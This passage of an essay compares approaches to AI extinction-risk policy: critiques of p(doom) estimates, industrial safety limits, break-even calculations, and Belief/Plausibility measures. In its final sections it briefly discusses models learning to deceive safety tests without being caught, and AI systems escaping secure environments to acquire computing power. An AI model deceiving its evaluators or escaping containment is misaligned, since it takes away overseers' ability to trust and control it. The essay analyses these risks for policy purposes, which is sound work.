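Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory links progress in AI to human extinction.

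Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring forecasters' track records barely penalises those who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between zero and one. Showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of rare risks cannot be detected.

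That conclusion is too strong, because a few hundred comparable events can expose a gross exaggeration. The numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred is rare enough to matter, and because the forecasters answer different questions. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. For extinction from AI, comparable events are hard to find.

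Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would limit what companies and users can do, and they are entitled to a better reason than an expert's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. For the same reason, they examine why estimates might be too high but set aside why they might be too low.

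One reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate the risk, yet also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Another reader imagined reliable news that aliens would arrive in 20 years, and argued that governments shouldn't ignore it just because they had no past cases and little theory to go on.

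A burden of proof partly answers this objection, since one side has to lose when evidence is missing. The rule works best when only the restricted party has something at stake. If an AI company's work might kill other people, those people can also reasonably reject a controversial belief, in their case the belief that the work is safe. The rule also does nothing to reduce the danger if the high estimates are right.

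In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting who can have powerful AI, because it relies on a single barrier and concentrates the market in a few companies. A later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted. It calls for stronger justification for measures that act before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies for other people's misuse, or bypass normal lawmaking. It also argues that restrictions would gain little time because openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

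Their position in November 2026 gives more weight to rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure how close it is to automating AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. They still expect AI's effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by its abilities, and they say that slowing change can provide valuable time. This case for resilience depends less on whether p(doom) is reliable, but it includes a forecast about how society will respond to an unprecedented technology. Like p(doom), that forecast is a judgement, though events will test it sooner.

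### Halting until someone shows it is safe

A former oil-industry engineer argues in a 2025 essay published by MIRI that missing evidence is a reason to stop. Refinery engineers sort hazards by severity and by yearly probability, rounded to the nearest factor of ten. They reduce any risk above a set limit and may shut the plant if they cannot. They require several layers of protection against accidents that could kill many people. According to the engineer, mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety with enough confidence.

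The table combines the essay's figures with the limit for ship collisions that American bridge engineers use:

| Activity | Tolerated risk | Who could die |
|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, largest single hazard routinely accepted | Roughly 1 in 10,000 a year | One person |
| Most important US bridges, collapse after a ship collision | 1 in 10,000 a year | People on the bridge |
| NASA mission with a crew | 1 in 270 per mission | The crew |
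| First atomic bomb test, Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | Everyone |

The engineer compares these limits with the 5% to 10% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The essay's guess is that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in research on controlling AI would cut it by another factor of 10. Even if both measures were taken and the ban cut the risk by a factor of 100, 5% would fall only to 1 in 20,000, about 17 times Compton's limit.

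The engineer concedes that the comparison is imperfect, partly because industrial limits apply to a single year. Spread evenly over a century, 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or five times the refinery limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or half the limit. But the refinery limit is for a single death, and engineers are much stricter about accidents that could kill thousands. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about 1 in 80 trillion a year for eight billion people. None of the published bounds for the RHIC collider is that low. Industrial practice suggests that the limit for extinction should be far below 1 in 10,000 a year, but it doesn't determine how far below.

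Industrial limits also usually apply to one hazard at one site, while the survey figure covers a whole field. If ten AI companies contributed equally to a 5% risk over a century, each would add about 1 in 20,000 a year, but everyone would still be exposed to the risk from all ten. Closing a refinery removes its hazard, but halting one AI company may not remove its share of the risk, because competitors may take over its customers and staff. The engineer therefore favours an international agreement.

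A halt would also delay AI's benefits. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 600,000 deaths a year. A 0.0075% chance of losing eight billion people carries the same number of expected deaths, so a year's delay would save lives on average only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points. This is a small reduction compared with an estimated risk of 5%, but it is not obvious that a delay would achieve it. The effect would depend largely on what researchers learned in the extra year. Consent also matters, because most people exposed to a risk from AI have had no say in it, unlike astronauts, who know their risk and accept it.

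The claim about mature industries describes their standards better than their history. American companies ran large reactors before anyone published a full calculation of their risk, the owner of the Key Bridge never calculated the risk from ships, and many safety rules followed accidents. The engineer's argument still works in a different form, because nobody could learn from extinction the way an industry can learn from a bridge collapse. This version depends on the possibility of an irreversible disaster, and someone still has to judge how likely that is.

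### Using judged numbers with care

Supporters of using judged probabilities point out that society already acts on them. A company may go bankrupt only once, yet investors estimate the chance from what they know about it, and their estimates affect its share price. The Cosmos Institute replies that bookmakers and insurers lose money when they are wrong, while nobody faces a penalty for a mistaken p(doom). This is a good reason to trust the share price more than p(doom), but it does not show that ignoring a judged risk of extinction leads to better decisions, because a government that does nothing is also acting on an assumption about the risk.

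A break-even calculation shows how much depends on the number. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe and *L* the loss if it happens. A measure costs a fraction *c* of that loss and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. It pays for itself if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* × *L*, or *p* > *c* / *r*

Suppose the measure costs 0.1% of the loss and removes a tenth of the risk. The break-even probability is 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. This lies between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. At 0.38%, the measure recovers only 38% of its cost, while at 3% the benefit is three times the cost. The break-even probability changes with the measure:

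| Cost, as a share of the loss | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | Never pays | 10% | 2% |

Superforecasters and AI experts should therefore agree about many measures despite their different estimates. Both groups should accept a measure that removes a tenth of the risk and costs 0.01% of the loss a catastrophe would cause, but reject one that costs 1% of that loss for the same reduction. Someone who puts the risk above 10% should accept the more expensive measure too.

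These costs are very large in monetary terms. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion, and 0.1% of it is $8 trillion, roughly 7% of a year's world output. At a risk of one in a million, removing a tenth of that risk would be worth $800 million. The calculation can justify substantial spending at probabilities far below any of the medians.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that basing AI policy on a small probability of catastrophe resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh almost any drawback of a policy meant to prevent it. Leaving out future generations avoids the most extreme results, though some people will think it undervalues humanity's survival. A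 reader of the essay replied that acting on small probabilities is often sensible, since nobody would want a critical part in a nuclear plant to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. But an engineer can test a replacement for that part, whereas an AI policy may have no measurable effect on the risk.

The value of *r* is also a judgement, and it could be negative. Suppose the measure that costs 0.1% of the loss has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, perhaps because it drives development into secret projects. On average it removes 2% of the risk, so the break-even probability rises from 1% to 5%, which is above the experts' median. Better evidence about whether a policy works may therefore matter as much as a better estimate of *p*.

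The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. If he means 0.1 percentage points, they would remove a thirtieth of the total risk under the experts' estimate of 3%, but more than a quarter under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. A small research programme could more plausibly remove a thirtieth of the risk than a quarter.

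Even an accurate probability may not be the information a decision requires. Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but gave little thought to whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. The forecast could have been perfect without helping the company decide what to build. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was 3% would still not know whether the main danger was a stolen model, a reckless company or a system that evades its operators.

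Being careful also means telling the public where a number came from. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities people hear, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure, so listeners assume that an AI researcher's 20% estimate does too. He compares the researcher to a financial adviser who says a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed.

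People can also interpret the same probability very differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that policymakers ask for more than a probability. He uses two measures from evidence theory, an established branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it will not happen.

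His example is a six-sided die of which the player has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The player wants to know about the next roll:

| Measure | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a star | One side out of six definitely has a star | 1/6, or 17% |
| Probability of a star | One of the three visible sides has a star | 1/3, or 33% |
| Plausibility of a star | Only two sides out of six definitely have no star | 4/6, or 67% |

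The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three unseen sides. If the player saw them all, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal. The 33% depends on the assumption that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. A player who thought each hidden side had an even chance of a star would estimate the probability at 42%.

Suppose someone sells tickets that pay $6 if the die lands on a star. On average a ticket is worth at least $1 and at most $4, so the player should buy one for 80 cents and refuse one for $5, whatever the hidden sides show. At $3, Belief and Plausibility do not determine whether to buy. A probability of 33% makes the ticket worth $2, so the player should refuse it, but that answer relies on a guess about the hidden sides. Belief and Plausibility thus show which decisions depend on a guess, but the decision-maker needs another rule for making those decisions.

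Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, in which the concerned participants put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. They might have had strong evidence on both sides, with a Belief of 25% in catastrophe and 75% in safety, or almost no evidence, with Beliefs of 0.1% and 0.3%. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence, which gives 25% in both cases. But the Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell whether more research is likely to change it.

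The two measures can also show where people disagree. The sceptics in that study gave 0.1%, but Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would then have had far more evidence of safety, and the useful debate would be about that evidence, not about scenarios in which AI kills everyone. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, because the reasons they gave suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe.

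Combining experts causes new difficulties. Suppose one expert says 15% and another, working independently, says 20%. If both mean that they have some evidence of catastrophe and know nothing else, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If they mean that the rest of their evidence points to safety, the calculation has three parts:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
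- Both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%, for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The combined Belief therefore ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chose, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. Experts who have read the same articles are also not independent, and Lohn recommends a different method for them.

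He also accepts that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities, and analysts have had less practice at it. He answers that the main purpose is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to be accurate. That is persuasive for an expert briefing, where two extra questions take little time, but less persuasive as a basis for deciding how strict a policy should be. Poorly understood technologies can have a high Plausibility of disaster simply because nobody has evidence that they are safe. A government that acted on Plausibility alone might have to halt many of them, while one that acted on Belief alone could ignore a new danger until it had done serious harm.

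### Measures that all four approaches support

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list policies that do not require agreement on p(doom) and that they expect to help however AI develops. These include research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, early warning systems, and more technical expertise in government.

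The other three approaches support most of the same policies. The engineer would probably consider them far too little, but they would supply some of the evidence for the safety cases that the essay says companies should produce. The essay also says companies should state the risk they think remains after all their safeguards, which a transparency rule could require. Under the break-even calculation, most of these policies cost little enough to be worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe is low. In Lohn's terms, incident reports and research reduce ignorance and so narrow the gap between Belief and Plausibility.

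Information is valuable even if it prevents no accident by itself. The measure discussed earlier costs 0.1% of the loss and removes a tenth of the risk. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%, the average is 1.69%, so a government should adopt the measure, for an expected net gain of 0.069% of the loss. If it could first find out which figure was right, it would adopt the measure only at 3%, and its expected gain would rise to 0.1%. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.031% of the loss, almost a third of the measure's cost. No reporting scheme would settle the question completely, but even partial evidence would have some value.

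Testing models before release also has fairly broad support. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats voluntary testing as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. The engineer's essay explains why a pass may be poor evidence of safety. MIRI's author distinguishes an obvious failure, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from a hidden one, such as a flat spare. If developers train a model until it passes a test for deception, they may teach it to deceive without being caught, which turns an obvious failure into a hidden one. Testing is more useful if developers keep some tests out of training and outsiders can check the results.

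The Cosmos Institute suggests methods that institutions already use when they lack a probability, such as funding several approaches at once, choosing cheap, reversible steps, and setting thresholds for observable harm. For example, governments could announce that they will impose stricter controls if an AI system escapes a secure environment and acquires its own computing power. People with very different estimates might accept such a rule, since those who think the event unlikely would not expect the controls to take effect. But the rule protects people only if a warning comes long enough before the catastrophe for governments to act.

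It is harder to agree on whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour this because it spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. They acknowledge that it could also make a superintelligent system harder to contain, and that compromise is unlikely to remove the conflict. Once people have downloaded a model, the company cannot recall their copies, although it can stop offering the model on its own servers.
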